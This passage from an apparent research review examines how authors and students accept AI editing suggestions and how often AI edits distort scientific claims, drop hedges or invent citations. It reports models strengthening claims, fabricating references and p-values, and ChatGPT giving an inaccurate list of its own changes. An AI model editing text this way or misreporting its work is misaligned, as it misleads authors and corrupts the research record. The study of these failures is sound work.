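Da Silva and colleagues also had language models edit the 90 starting abstracts. They used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, then the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and added Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for comparison. With a prompt that spelled out the scoring criteria, the models raised the weaker half of the abstracts from an average percentile of 27 to 47. In the stronger half, coherence fell by 14 percentile points and framing (the placement of context and claims) fell by 12.

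Some of this would happen with any thorough rewrite, which will probably make an unusually coherent abstract less coherent and improve an incoherent one. On coherence, the weaker abstracts gained about 10 points while the stronger ones lost 14, and the overall average barely changed. On agency, the weaker ones gained 34 points and the stronger ones lost fewer than 4, so there the models did more than pull scores towards the middle. The models' instructions also included the program's scoring criteria, and scores improved less with ordinary instructions.

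Human edits also tended to do this. In the highest-scoring quarter of passages, every family of human edits lowered the score on average. Still, an author with a good abstract has reason to be wary of asking a model simply to "improve" it. The share of flawed suggestions probably depends on the quality of the draft as well as the model, so an author who has learned to trust a model on rough drafts may trust it too much on a polished one.

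In another test, the researchers took 200 passages that people had edited and asked the models to improve the same ones. In this sample, 37% of the human edits covered a sentence or more, compared with 86% of the models' edits. When the researchers told the models to keep to the scope of the human edits, the figure was still 53%.

This may be the paper's most practical result for in-editor revision. An author who asks for a better phrase will often get a different sentence, and she is least likely to check the part she didn't ask about. Da Silva and colleagues observe that such changes are hard to spot by eye, especially in long texts. A diff would mark them. Narrower edits are easier to check but helped less. On the weakest abstracts, the models' gains were about 5 percentile points smaller when the models were instructed to stay within scope.

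### Neglect or a correct verdict

Light editing of AI text is as ambiguous as the small changes that students made with anchored comments. Participants may have accepted the text without examining it because it read smoothly, or they may have read it carefully and found little to fix.

The acceptance rates slightly favour the more charitable explanation. Reviewers who weren't told the source accepted 70.6% of the edited AI abstracts and 73.0% of the edited human ones, so the lighter editing did no obvious harm. But the difference has a margin of error of about 8 points, and the scoring rule treated the two kinds of abstract differently. The experiment also had no comparison group of unedited AI abstracts, so it can't show whether the participants improved the model's work or whether reviewers would have liked it just as much unedited.

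Reviewers could not be relied on to catch every error either, because they compared the edited abstract with the published one, not with the full paper. They might notice a missing result or a contradiction but miss a modest exaggeration. One of the GPT-4o abstracts reproduced in the study says that the capabilities of a method for manipulating 3D shapes "democratize access to advanced 3D modeling techniques". The published abstract does not make this claim, and the prompt included an instruction not to embellish.

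Hazra and colleagues planted no errors, and they describe checking the excerpts for accuracy but not the abstracts that GPT-4o wrote from them, so the number of flaws that participants could have caught is unknown. Experts could easily mark the unsupported claims in the AI abstracts, since there are only 45. About ten participants edited each one, and researchers could use the saved texts to measure how often they removed those claims and whether disclosure helped. The experts could also mark sound sentences, so that researchers could check whether participants cut those just as often.

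Participants also had no accept or reject buttons. The AI text was already in the editor, so they had to type only if they wanted to change it. This made them more like authors whose software applies edits directly, or who have asked a model to draft an abstract, than like authors reviewing proposed changes.

The participants were working on other people's papers. They could check an abstract against 1,000 words excerpted from the paper, but they couldn't know that an experiment had nearly failed or that a result held for only one dataset. Authors editing their own abstracts would know these things, and they would have more to lose than a $15 bonus.

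### Researchers and their own papers

The largest experiment on researchers' own manuscripts tested AI comments rather than AI edits. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied 31,020 papers posted on arXiv, a public server for research papers, in the first half of 2024. For a randomly chosen half, the team emailed the authors a link to a private page with AI feedback on their paper, which consisted of a review, alternative titles and a grammar check. The other authors received nothing.

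Over the next month, papers with feedback averaged 0.044 new versions and the others 0.039, a relative increase of 12.55% (*p* < .05), or about one extra revision for every 200 papers. The figure includes authors who never opened the page and excludes revisions made for a journal but not added to the public copy. The email alone may also have reminded some authors of a revision they had been putting off. However, Wang and colleagues point to signs that the extra changes concerned content more than wording, though they call that analysis exploratory.

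The increase was significant only among authors earlier in their careers, those with fewer influential papers, those outside English-speaking countries and those whose papers cited less prior work. Wang and colleagues see AI feedback as most valuable to people with few colleagues to ask. That is plausible, but these authors may also be less able to recognize bad advice, like the students in the experiment by Tao and colleagues who lacked the knowledge to catch the fabricated theory. Both explanations predict the same revision rates, so separating them would require grading the feedback and checking which parts each group followed.

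*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) comes closer to showing how authors judge such advice. It reports Google's survey of researchers who had received the tool's comments on their submissions to two conferences, STOC in theoretical computer science and ICML in machine learning.

| Authors' answers | STOC (124 authors) | ICML (733 authors) |
|---|---|---|
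| The tool improved the paper's clarity or readability | 85.1% | 87.0% |
| The feedback was mostly or all grounded | 55.8% | 64.8% |

Over 90% also called the feedback very or mostly helpful. If everyone answered both questions, at least a third of the STOC authors and a quarter of the ICML authors found it helpful without considering it mostly grounded. They had apparently noticed bad comments and still found good ones, as a discriminating reader must. Among the ICML authors, 31% said they had run entirely new experiments because of the feedback.

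But the survey relies on authors' own judgment. An author who believed a baseless comment would have counted it as grounded, so the survey can't detect the errors that matter most. People who disliked the tool may also have been less likely to respond.

Stated plans are even weaker evidence. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), an overview of AI in scientific publishing, describes an assistant that checked authors' submission checklists. More than 70% of survey respondents who had used it found it useful, and a similar share intended to revise their paper or checklist. Their intention to revise doesn't show whether the advice was right. *PaperDoctor* (2026), which presents a tool that checks a paper's claims and reruns some of its experiments, reports 70.6% agreement in a test on 30 unfinished papers. That figure concerns the quality of the feedback, and an author could agree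 with all of it without checking any.

Researchers have also received AI suggestions on their peer reviews. *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026) describes a tool at ICLR, another machine learning conference, that checked reviews for vague remarks, possible misunderstandings of the paper and an unprofessional tone. It sent suggestions privately and did not edit the reviews, so reviewers had to make any changes themselves. The tools for authors' own papers also gave feedback and left the revisions to the researcher. Results from these tools are therefore more relevant to anchored comments than to patches.

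## What usage logs, surveys and interviews show

Usage logs and interviews both show that people who revise their own texts with AI accept many of the suggestions they ask for. It is harder to learn whether they would have rejected a flawed suggestion, because logs record only what they clicked and interviews cover only the decisions they remember.

### PaperDebugger's three counts

PaperDebugger, the Overleaf extension that shows suggestions as diffs, logs how authors use it on real manuscripts. From May to November 2025, Hou and colleagues counted 1,073 diffs viewed, 375 suggestions copied and 359 patches inserted. They conclude that users make several refinements in a session instead of taking the first answer, and that they frequently inspect diffs before applying changes.

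The last conclusion is based on the assumption that people viewed each diff before applying the suggestion. The totals are compatible with this order, since copies and insertions together come to only 734. At least 339 views therefore led to neither, perhaps because people rejected those suggestions or opened the same diff twice. But the totals do not show that a view preceded every insertion. If the tool lets people insert a patch without opening its diff, all the views could be of suggestions that people copied or left alone. If the extension opens the diff automatically, a "view" means only that the diff was on the screen.

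Hou and colleagues call all three events refinement, but someone who views a diff and inserts the patch produces two of them without asking for another version or changing a word by hand. The paper reports 797 threads (conversations with the tool), or about 2.3 events per thread, which is about what people would produce if they looked once and took the first answer. It also lists only 78 registered users, 23 of them active in the previous 30 days, so a few heavy users could account for most of the events.

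Some users did judge the suggestions they received. One complaint was that "suggestions feel CS-like", meaning that the prose suited computer science better than the user's own field. Users also noticed that the tool did worse on long documents.

The paper reports no rejections, viewing times, later corrections or ratings of the suggestions. It refers readers to the project's repository for more analysis, but the README there, in which Hou and colleagues describe the features and the installation, had no usage figures in December 2025. To reveal uncritical acceptance, a log would need quite a lot more:

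| What the log would record | What it would add |
|---|---|
| One identifier for each suggestion, shared by its views, copies and insertions | Whether the person looked before accepting |
| Who opened the diff (the author or the software) and how long it stayed open | A limit on how much she can have read |
| Dismissals, and suggestions she never touched | A denominator for the acceptance rate |
| The sentence as it stood an hour later and at submission | Corrections and reversals |
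| An anonymous code for each user | Whether a few people dominate the totals |
| A grade for each suggestion, from an expert who does not know what the author decided | Discrimination |

Only the last row separates sound suggestions from flawed ones, and no software can fill it in by recording what the author does. Viewing times would help identify some suggestions that authors inserted without reading. At 240 words a minute, a 60-word patch takes 15 seconds to read, so an author who inserts it after two seconds has not read it. An author who inserts it after a minute may have read it closely or may have been doing something else.

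### Suggestions people asked for and suggestions they did not

*Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents* (2025) reports somewhat more detailed logs. For a week, 30 people, mostly university teachers and students, worked in 14 small groups on their own writing projects or, if they had none, on an essay about AI. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, put its suggestions in comments. Writers could append a suggestion to the selected text, replace the text with it, or copy it, and they could first compare the old and new wording side by side.

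People accepted 152 suggestions, not counting one group whose logs went missing. Of these, 136 came from the 92 comments that people had started, usually to ask the model about a particular passage. The other 16 came from the 376 comments that the model had placed itself while carrying out a task across the whole document. People therefore accepted about 1.5 suggestions per comment they had started, and about 0.04 per comment the model had placed.

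The 4% acceptance rate does not show that writers were discerning. The researchers explain that a requested suggestion appears where the writer is already working, whereas a task could scatter many comments through the document, and people who felt overwhelmed ignored some of them. If 80% of the 376 comments were sound, and all 16 accepted comments were among those, writers would have accepted about 5% of the sound comments and none of the others, so their discrimination would still be only about 5 points.

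The result complicates one worry about in-editor revision, that writers given too many suggestions will accept them all without checking. Here, too many suggestions led writers to ignore comments, because ignoring a comment left the text unchanged and accepting it took a click. In an editor with an accept-all button, the same tired writer can quickly clear the suggestions by accepting every one.

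The logs also recorded the time between a suggestion appearing and a writer accepting it. Writers took just under two minutes on average to accept a reply to their own comment, and about four seconds at the fastest. They accepted the model's unprompted comments after 40 seconds on average, and after less than one second at the fastest, which is too short to read anything. When the reply was to a colleague's comment, they took an hour on average, mostly because group members worked at different times. This interval is therefore a poor measure of reading unless the log also shows that someone had the suggestion open.

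People started 80 exchanges in which the model replied. In 57 of them, or about seven in ten, the conversation ended with that reply. In 17, the writer went back to the model to negotiate a better version, and in the other six the rest of the group joined in. The high share of single-reply exchanges doesn't fit well with the account PaperDebugger's developers give. However, writers could also edit appended text before giving it final approval, and the conversation counts don't include suggestions refined that way.

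A keystroke log would record that typing. *ScholaWrite* (2025) followed ten computer science graduate students in the United States as they wrote conference papers in Overleaf. A browser extension recorded each keystroke, and the researchers labelled the intention behind it, such as improving fluency. Each entry includes the text before and after the change, so an analyst could see whether an author later returned to a phrase. To study how authors treat a model's suggestions, the analyst would also need to know which phrases came from a model. For the 869 logs used by Da Silva and colleagues, by contrast, the origin of the abstract is known, but participants received a whole text to edit and no separate suggestions to accept.

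Acceptance rates from Writefull or Overleaf would cover far more authors and would be useful mainly for comparing kinds of edits. They would not show which authors read the edits. If authors accepted 90% of comma changes and 60% of rewritten sentences, they might be judging the rewrites more strictly, or the rewrites might be worse.

### Does refinement go with scrutiny?

The largest body of data on this comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The *AI Fluency Index* (Anthropic, 2026) covers 9,830 conversations on the company's chat site from one week in January 2026. (A footnote dates the week to January 2025, apparently by mistake.) A Claude model judged whether each conversation contained each of 11 behaviours, such as clarifying the goal, checking facts or asking the model to explain its reasoning.

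In 85.7% of the conversations, users built on earlier answers to improve their work instead of accepting the first response. Users in these conversations were 5.6 times as likely as those in the others to question the model's reasoning, and four times as likely to point out missing context. Anthropic advises people to treat a first answer as a starting point.

That advice is sensible, but the ratio is weak support for it because Anthropic's comparison doesn't adjust for conversation length. Longer conversations give people more chances to question the model's reasoning. If every follow-up message had a 2% chance of doing so, such a question would appear in 2% of conversations with one follow-up and about 11% of conversations with six. The ratio would be 5.7 even if people were equally careful in both.

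The categories also overlap. Someone who writes "Why did you say the dose reduced relapses? Please fix that" has questioned the reasoning and refined the answer in one message, so part of the association comes from how the categories are defined. Careful people may also do more of both. Anthropic warns that the relationships are correlational and that a common factor, such as the difficulty of the task, could explain them.

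Another result in the same study fits badly with the idea that refining makes people scrutinise. In 12.3% of conversations, Claude produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, which includes documents, code and interactive tools. People behaved differently in those conversations:

| Behaviour | Difference when Claude produced an artifact (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Clarified their goal | +14.7 |
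| Specified a format | +14.5 |
| Gave examples | +13.4 |
| Iterated and refined | +9.7 |
| Identified missing context | −5.2 |
| Checked facts | −3.7 |
| Questioned the model's reasoning | −3.1 |

Artifact conversations had more refinement than other conversations but less questioning. If questioning rose with refinement at the rate the 5.6 ratio suggests, artifact conversations should have had about 9% more questioning than the rest. The falls are small but unlikely to be due to chance, because with 1,209 artifact conversations, the margin of error on each difference is at most about 3 points.

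Anthropic suggests that people may see no need to question polished output because it looks finished. This would fit with *Reactive Writers*, in which some participants accepted suggestions because the prose was well formed. However, many artifacts are programs or page designs, where factual precision may matter less. People can also test a program by running it or show a draft to a colleague, and chat transcripts don't record either check. They also don't record when an author compares a rewritten paragraph with her data tables and finds it correct.

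The sample is also a problem for studying chat revision of papers, because Anthropic kept only conversations with several exchanges. This excludes authors who paste in a paragraph, ask for better English and copy the first answer, and they may be the least critical users of all. The study also covers every kind of task, with no separate figures for research writing. Anthropic has an interest in how people see its product, though the fall in checking does not make the product look good.

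Whether a refinement shows scrutiny depends on what the person asked for. An author who asks three times for a shorter version of "The higher dose tended to reduce relapses" may end up with "The higher dose reduced relapses" without having considered the change of verb. A single request to restore "tended to" would show that she had considered it. Anthropic's classifier would count both cases as refinement, and the first would look more diligent because it involved more requests.

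The number of edits also can't establish whether writers examined the suggestions. In the ownership experiment by Zhang and colleagues, suggestions that imitated the writer's style raised the share of AI text in the drafts without significantly changing how many edits writers made. The writers may have let more pass unexamined, or the personalised sentences may have needed less work.

### "Accept, accept"

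Du and Chen (2026), in *Exploring English for academic purposes learners’ engagement with ChatGPT-4 in academic writing*, recorded the screens of eight students at a private language institute in China as they revised essays with ChatGPT. Within 48 hours, each student watched the recording and explained their decisions. Among studies of student writers, this one comes closest to combining a usage log with self-reports.

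The paper has become known for a remark by one student. She had paid for a premium subscription, clicked "accept, accept" and decided that the process was meaningless, because she would make the same mistakes the next time she wrote. Tao and colleagues, for example, cite the paper as a study in which students reported mechanically clicking "accept, accept" for everything, though only she said this. She may have been describing a program other than ChatGPT, which answers in a chat window, usually without buttons for accepting edits. Elsewhere she praises ChatGPT for treating her "like a student" and explaining its corrections.

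Du and Chen counted the suggestions each student used, separating higher-order matters, such as argument and organisation, from lower-order ones, such as grammar and phrasing. The student who made the remark is P6 in their table.

| Student | Higher-order accepted | Lower-order accepted | All accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 25 of 25 | 6 of 20 | 69% |
| P2 | 20 of 26 | 1 of 7 | 64% |
| P3 | 20 of 22 | 12 of 17 | 82% |
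| P4 | 20 of 21 | 27 of 35 | 84% |
| P5 | 11 of 15 | 19 of 23 | 79% |
| P6 | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 | 92% |
| P7 | 9 of 10 | 20 of 27 | 78% |
| P8 | 2 of 5 | 30 of 37 | 76% |
| All | 119 of 137 (87%) | 127 of 179 (71%) | 78% |

P6, who described herself as clicking through everything, accepted 24 of 26 suggestions and rejected two. Hers was the highest acceptance rate of the eight students, but a student with the group's average tendency to accept would take at least 24 of 26 about one time in twenty, so one such result among eight students would not be surprising. Her self-description could not have been inferred from the counts alone.

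Students accepted a larger share of the higher-order suggestions than of the lower-order ones. Du and Chen write that students took up lower-order feedback more frequently, but this is true of the totals (127 against 119) only because students received more lower-order suggestions. P1 contributed much of the gap in acceptance rates by accepting all 25 higher-order suggestions and rejecting 14 of 20 about language. Without P1, the rates are 84% for higher-order suggestions and 76% for lower-order ones. This pattern would be worrying if it held among research authors, because a change to an argument usually takes more thought to judge than a change of preposition. It may also mean only that ChatGPT's advice on these students' arguments was good.

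The students' explanations are more encouraging than the famous quotation. Five of the eight compared suggestions with what they already knew or had read. One refused to replace a dash with a colon because sample essays on an official website used dashes as he did. Du and Chen state that their acceptance counts do not measure how much students evaluated each suggestion before deciding.

One of their examples also shows why students who rely on a chat reply may have trouble evaluating it. A student submitted a paragraph about a singer who had lost his sight in a car accident, and ChatGPT rewrote it and listed its changes. According to the list, "Such examples abound in life" became "There are numerous examples of this in real life", but that sentence does not appear in the rewrite. The list also omits a sentence that ChatGPT added at the end, about the singer turning adversity into an opportunity.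 A student who checked the list instead of the paragraph would have reviewed a change that ChatGPT had not made and missed the added sentence, which a diff would have marked.

### Students who made their own diffs

In a study by Zhang, Ai and colleagues (2026), *Is Gen AI an editor or a revision tool?*, fifty first-year students at a Chinese university wrote an essay without AI and then revised it with a chatbot of their choice. As part of the assignment, they had to copy out the revised version by hand and mark every difference from their own draft in coloured pen. The researchers then interviewed 18 of them.

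Some students still reported accepting the AI's changes passively, others took what they wanted, and a third group questioned the suggestions and adjusted their prompts. So even finding and colouring each change did not make everyone evaluate it. This is limited evidence against diffs, however, because a student could have settled on the AI's version before marking the changes. A patch shows the changes while the author can still reject them.

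The researchers chose the 18 to represent different ways of using AI that they had noticed in the students' drafts and chat records. The interviews therefore show that passive acceptance occurred, but not how common it was.

Other studies try to infer students' engagement from their requests. *Exploring Critical Engagement with GAI in Academic Writing*, a conference poster, analyses 102 prompts that 41 undergraduates gave ChatGPT while revising (about 2.5 each) and finds that most students engaged at a shallow to moderate level. *Co-Writing with AI* (2026), a study of students' writing workflows, likewise classes asking for an outline as shallow and asking the model to reorder the student's own points as deep. Such labels describe how much of the work the student kept. They don't show whether the student examined the output, since a student could take a requested outline apart or paste in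 a reordering unread.

### What surveys ask

The most quoted survey figure comes from Mujeeb and colleagues (2026), who questioned 156 students in Pakistan. According to Tao and colleagues, 35% of the students said they accepted AI suggestions for English academic writing without critical evaluation. The sampling error is about 7.5 percentage points either way, if the students are representative of a larger group.

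The figure is close to the 31% of students who accepted all eight suggestions one by one in the experiment by Tao and colleagues, who describe their result as echoing the earlier self-reports. But the two numbers measure different things. Mujeeb and colleagues' students described a habit, while Tao and colleagues observed one sitting in which half the suggestions were flawed, so accepting all eight was always a mistake. With ordinary suggestions, a student might read all eight, find them sound and accept them all. By the same measure, she would be grouped with the 31%, even though she could truthfully say that she evaluates what she accepts.

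Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, only 11% of participants said they did not check a model's output at all. "Critical evaluation" is a stricter standard than checking, and a student who glances at a corrected comma may not think she has critically evaluated it. But people tend to overstate how carefully they read, since few like to admit to a researcher that they don't read what they submit. The percentages don't show which effect is larger.

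Surveys of researchers on other questions give only indirect evidence of whether they check AI suggestions. Overleaf's survey covers how many of its users work with AI, not whether they check its output. Google's survey of conference authors is more relevant, because many of them had apparently sorted good comments from bad. A more informative survey would ask authors about the last suggestion they rejected and what was wrong with it. Authors who can't remember rejecting any may have had a very good model, or they may not have been reading the suggestions.

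Interviews give some idea of where checking is likely to fail. Reza and colleagues' review cites a study in which writers accepted more AI help in areas where they lacked expertise. For a scientist writing in a second language, that area may be English phrasing. She has good reason to want help with it, but she may easily miss that "reduced" is a stronger claim than her data support, unless she treats the word choice as a question about her study rather than her English.

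### Where the two kinds of evidence meet

Both kinds of evidence show that responses to suggestions vary widely, even within one person. P1 accepted every suggestion about larger matters but rejected most about language, and P6 called her own clicking meaningless but rejected two suggestions. Several of the interview studies label people as critical or uncritical users, which hides this variation. People answering a survey about their general habits have to average over hundreds of varied decisions.

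In all of them, acceptance is also common when people have asked for help. But a high acceptance rate is compatible with almost any level of judgement. Suppose 10% of the suggestions in Du and Chen's study, or about 32 of the 316, were flawed. The students accepted 246 in all, so their discrimination (the acceptance rate for sound suggestions minus the rate for flawed ones) would be 87 points if they rejected every flawed suggestion and −25 if they accepted every one.

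Self-reports can't narrow that range, because a person who misses a flaw doesn't know that she missed it. She will honestly report that she checked the suggestion and found it fine. Replaying the screen recording helps her recall what she was thinking but doesn't tell her what she missed. Diaries have the same limit. Tao and colleagues describe a teaching programme by Alshehri and colleagues in which Saudi students logged their prompts, the outputs they consulted, and each decision to accept or reject, with a reason. Such a log contains the rejections and reasons that PaperDebugger's counts lack. But nobody in that study compared the decisions with the quality of the suggestions, and the reported gain in critical thinking is the students' own assessment.

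An example from Du and Chen's data shows how a doubtful edit can go unquestioned in both the usage log and the student's own comments. P7, the student who defended his dashes, had written that high pay would let him give his family a good home, plenty of food and "nice birthday presents". ChatGPT called "nice" vague and suggested "thoughtful birthday gifts". More money can buy nicer presents, but it does not make them more thoughtful, so the new word weakens the sentence's point. The log records the change as an accepted suggestion, and the entry for what P7 said when he watched the recording is just "Accepted."

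## Errors in AI edits and in published papers

Unexamined edits can do harm in research writing because language models sometimes change scientific claims. When researchers asked models only to paraphrase or polish scientific text, the models often made its claims sound more certain. Published papers also contain invented references and leftover chatbot remarks, which show that some authors did not check what a model gave them. These errors are the easiest to spot. A verb that a model has made stronger is harder to notice because it looks like ordinary writing.

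### How often polishing changes a claim

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to paraphrase 397 single-sentence research findings from fields such as biology and psychology. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, then compared each paraphrase with its original, both unlabeled, and judged which stated the finding with more certainty. Between 37.5% and 64% of the paraphrases changed the level of certainty, which a paraphrase should preserve.

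| Model | Paraphrased findings: certainty changed | Claims in abstracts: certainty changed | Claims in abstracts: more certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 15.0% | 11.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 22.8% | 21.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 24.8% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 18.4% | 15.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 15.8% | 12.3% |

The last two columns come from a separate test on 500 whole abstracts, with tasks that included summarising. At those rates, an abstract with five main claims would have about 0.6 to 1.1 of them strengthened on average. Belem and colleagues have not yet validated their measure for whole abstracts against human judgement and call the result initial evidence.

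The sentence measure has better support. Together, 129 people judged 240 of the pairs. They agreed only weakly about certainty, but GPT-5.4 mini matched their average judgment better than a typical person did. Given the weak agreement, some of the changes are probably too slight for every reader to notice. Tentative findings fared worst. In the tasks on scientific findings, which also included rewriting them as news, four of the five models raised the certainty of at least half of the least certain sentences.

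Adding three instructions (keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported, preserve the certainty) only reduced the average share of paraphrases with altered certainty from 50.6% to 40.1%. Larger models were not reliably better at preserving certainty. In the news task, Claude Opus 4.7 changed certainty in 55.7% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, but GPT-5.4 did no better than its smallest version.

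Authors usually want better prose, not a paraphrase, and asking for better prose can invite exaggeration. *Paper Pilot* (Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni, 2026) asked GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 to make three carefully hedged paragraphs "more polished and compelling for a top-tier journal". A program counted a revision as drifting if it removed hedges, added promotional words such as "dramatically", or added a number that was not in the data. All 45 revisions drifted, and they lost 151 hedges in total, an average of more than three each. GPT-4o mini also added 54 promotional words, while GPT-5.2 added two. Strict rules against unsupported changes cut drifting revisions to 28 of 45.

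Jha and colleagues wrote the three paragraphs themselves, and 45 revisions of three paragraphs are much weaker evidence than revisions of 45 paragraphs would be. The request also used the word "compelling", so some of what the models did was what they were asked to do. Counting hedges doesn't show whether a paragraph had too many, so even cutting "may possibly" to "may" counts as drift.

August, Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT enhance equity for global health publications?*, had GPT-4o copy-edit eight paragraphs from two draft papers by Ugandan health researchers, and judged each of its 83 edits for readability. They considered 51 improvements, 20 neutral and 12 harmful. A professional editor made 21 such edits, and 19 of them were improvements. GPT-4o was prompted to report unclear passages instead of rewriting them, but it reported none, while the human editor flagged seven.

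About one readability edit in seven was therefore flawed, nearly three times the 5% in this report's earlier worked examples. With so few edits from only two papers, the true share could easily be half or one and a half times that. Those 12 edits harmed only style and flow. More seriously, GPT-4o removed 10 pieces of key information from one of the papers, including citations and a reference to a table. An author who reads the new version for style may not notice they are gone, because the paragraph reads well without them. GPT-4o also marked none of its changes. August and colleagues spent about 30 minutes per paper making a version with tracked changes, which an in-editor diff would have saved them.

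A model asked to correct only grammar can still change a text's meaning. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars. One student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready". Claude Haiku's grammar edit reversed the comparison, so that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and dropped "perhaps" but kept the claim that America is not ready. The edited sentence therefore contradicted itself. The model also had an expert's comments on the essay, which might explain additions to the text but probably not this reversal. The study mainly measured how far each revision moved an essay in a numerical representation of meaning. The models moved the essays further than the students' own revisions did, but the study gives no rate for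 errors like this one.

Errors can also build up if nobody reads the text between requests. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested this with 19 models and documents from 52 fields, including computer code and music notation. Even the best models had corrupted an average of 25% of the content after 20 interactions. The errors were sparse but severe, so an author who spot-checked the first few rounds might find nothing wrong.

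If authors accept many edits of this kind, published prose should contain fewer hedges. *SciZoom* (2026) finds that hedging words in machine-learning abstracts fell 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, after language models came into use. However, that is only about one fewer hedge for every twelve 200-word abstracts. Authors may also have become bolder for reasons unrelated to these models.

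### From "was associated with" to "reduced"

Suppose the author of the relapse study writes, "In this cohort, the higher dose was associated with fewer relapses during follow-up." The model offers "The higher dose reduced relapses during follow-up." It is shorter by six words and reads better. A diff would look like this:

> ~~In this cohort, the~~ **The** higher dose ~~was associated with fewer~~ **reduced** relapses during follow-up.

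The diff shows that the verb changed and "In this cohort" was deleted. The author still has to remember that doctors chose the doses, which rules out "reduced", and judge whether the result is likely to hold for other patients.

She can first ask an easier question, whether the edit changed the claim at all. *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026) gives a strict test for this and has a model apply it to AI polishing. An edit passes only if the claims keep the same strength and scope and the numbers, citations and evidence stay the same. It may not add, remove or alter a hedge, or turn an aim into an achievement. The relapse edit fails on both strength and scope, which a reader could see without knowing anything about the study. An author in a hurry could restore the old wording whenever a language edit fails the test. She would occasionally lose a sound correction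 to a claim, but she had asked only for language edits.

Automatic checks might miss this edit. The original sentence contains none of the ten words that *SciZoom* counts as hedges, such as "may" and "suggest". Both versions also express certainty, the first about an association and the second about an effect, so a measure of certainty may not reliably detect the difference.

Models also leave out limits on a finding's scope when they summarise. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) examined almost 5,000 summaries by ten models. According to Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, the models drew inaccurate conclusions in up to 73% of cases. Summarising gives a model more opportunity to make this error than editing a sentence does, but an author who asks a model to shorten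 a discussion or draft an abstract is asking for a summary.

### When the model has to supply facts

An author who asks an assistant to "add a citation here" is asking for a fact the model may not have. Jha and colleagues tested this by asking models for a section on six topics, with a citation for each, and supplying four real papers that covered only four of the topics. Of GPT-5.2's 135 citations, 34 (25%) could not be traced to a source or gave the wrong authors or year. GPT-4o mini invented no citations but wrote confident, uncited text about the two topics without papers. In a preliminary test with small made-up datasets, the researchers asked for results that the data did not contain, such as a *p*-value. GPT-4o mini invented a number every time and GPT-5.2 did so 73% of the time.

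Instructions worked better for citations than for hedges. Neither model invented a citation (0 of 168) when the prompt limited it to the supplied papers and told it to mark any gaps. But when the user said in a follow-up that the editor would not accept placeholders, GPT-4o mini gave an improper citation for 26 of 36 unsupported topics, and GPT-5.2 did so for 2 of 24. A model may therefore supply a reference only because the author insists on one.

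Clicking a citation's link is a poor way to tell whether the citation is real. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, GPT-4o invented 35 of the 176 citations in its reviews of mental health research. It gave 33 of the invented citations a DOI, the permanent identifier of a published article, and 21 of those DOIs led to real articles on other topics. An author has to compare the title and author names on the page that opens with those in the citation.

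Aaron Tay, who heads data services at a university library in Singapore, tested 100 references from academic search tools and found that these tools almost never invent references, because they retrieve real papers and verify each citation with ordinary code. The remaining errors include real papers cited for claims they do not support. If in-editor assistants work this way, invented references should become rare, but unsupported citations will be harder to catch because the author will have to read the cited paper.

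### Invented references in published papers

An invented reference is unusually good evidence that nobody checked that piece of text, because anyone who looked for the cited paper would fail to find it. Counting invented references across whole literatures is harder than checking a single one. *GhostCite* (2026), which presents a tool for counting them, attributes the difficulty to varied citation formats, incomplete indexes and the lack of a standard procedure.

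The largest audit to identify individual cases appeared as a letter to *The Lancet* in May 2026. Maxim Topaz and colleagues scanned 2,471,758 open-access biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026, according to the extract in beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*. They found 4,046 probable fabrications among 97.1 million references they could verify, as CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives the share of affected papers as one in 2,828 for 2023, one in 458 for 2025 and one in 277 for the first seven weeks of 2026. (CIDRAP describes a twelvefold rise from 2023 through 2025. These shares rose about sixfold, so the larger figure probably counts references instead of papers.)

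With numbers this small, even a very accurate program would give misleading results. If it wrongly flagged one genuine reference in 10,000, it would produce about 9,700 false alarms, more than twice the audit's total. Topaz and colleagues therefore filtered out false positives and validated results by hand. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, started with 464 suspicious references and confirmed 30 as invented, in 14 papers. Some of the other 434 may also be invented, since the study counted only provable cases. In one confirmed case, the title and venue were real but every author was wrong.

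The Lancet audit probably undercounts invented references, because it kept only those with a PubMed identifier, and many invented ones may lack one. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), Zhao and colleagues used a method that can find more. They searched about 2.5 million papers from four repositories for references that matched nothing in scholarly databases, then compared the unmatched rate with the rate before language models. Mind Matters quotes their estimate of 146,900 invented citations in 2025 alone, 36 times the Lancet total for three years. The comparison with earlier years removes ordinary mistakes, but it also attributes to language models anything else that has since made references harder to match. The method also can't identify which references are invented.

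Conference papers have higher rates. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined every paper from the ACL, NAACL and EMNLP conferences on language processing in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 papers contained an invented reference, and half of those were at EMNLP 2025. Nature's *Hallucinated citations are polluting the scientific literature. What can be done?* (2026) gives yearly rates for what appears to be the same analysis, which covered nearly 18,000 papers according to Briefly's digest of the article. Nature and Grounded AI, a British company, also ran a separate analysis and confirmed invalid references in 65 of more than 4,000 publications from five large publishers, according to The Slop News' *Tens of thousands of scientific papers now cite sources that don't exist*.

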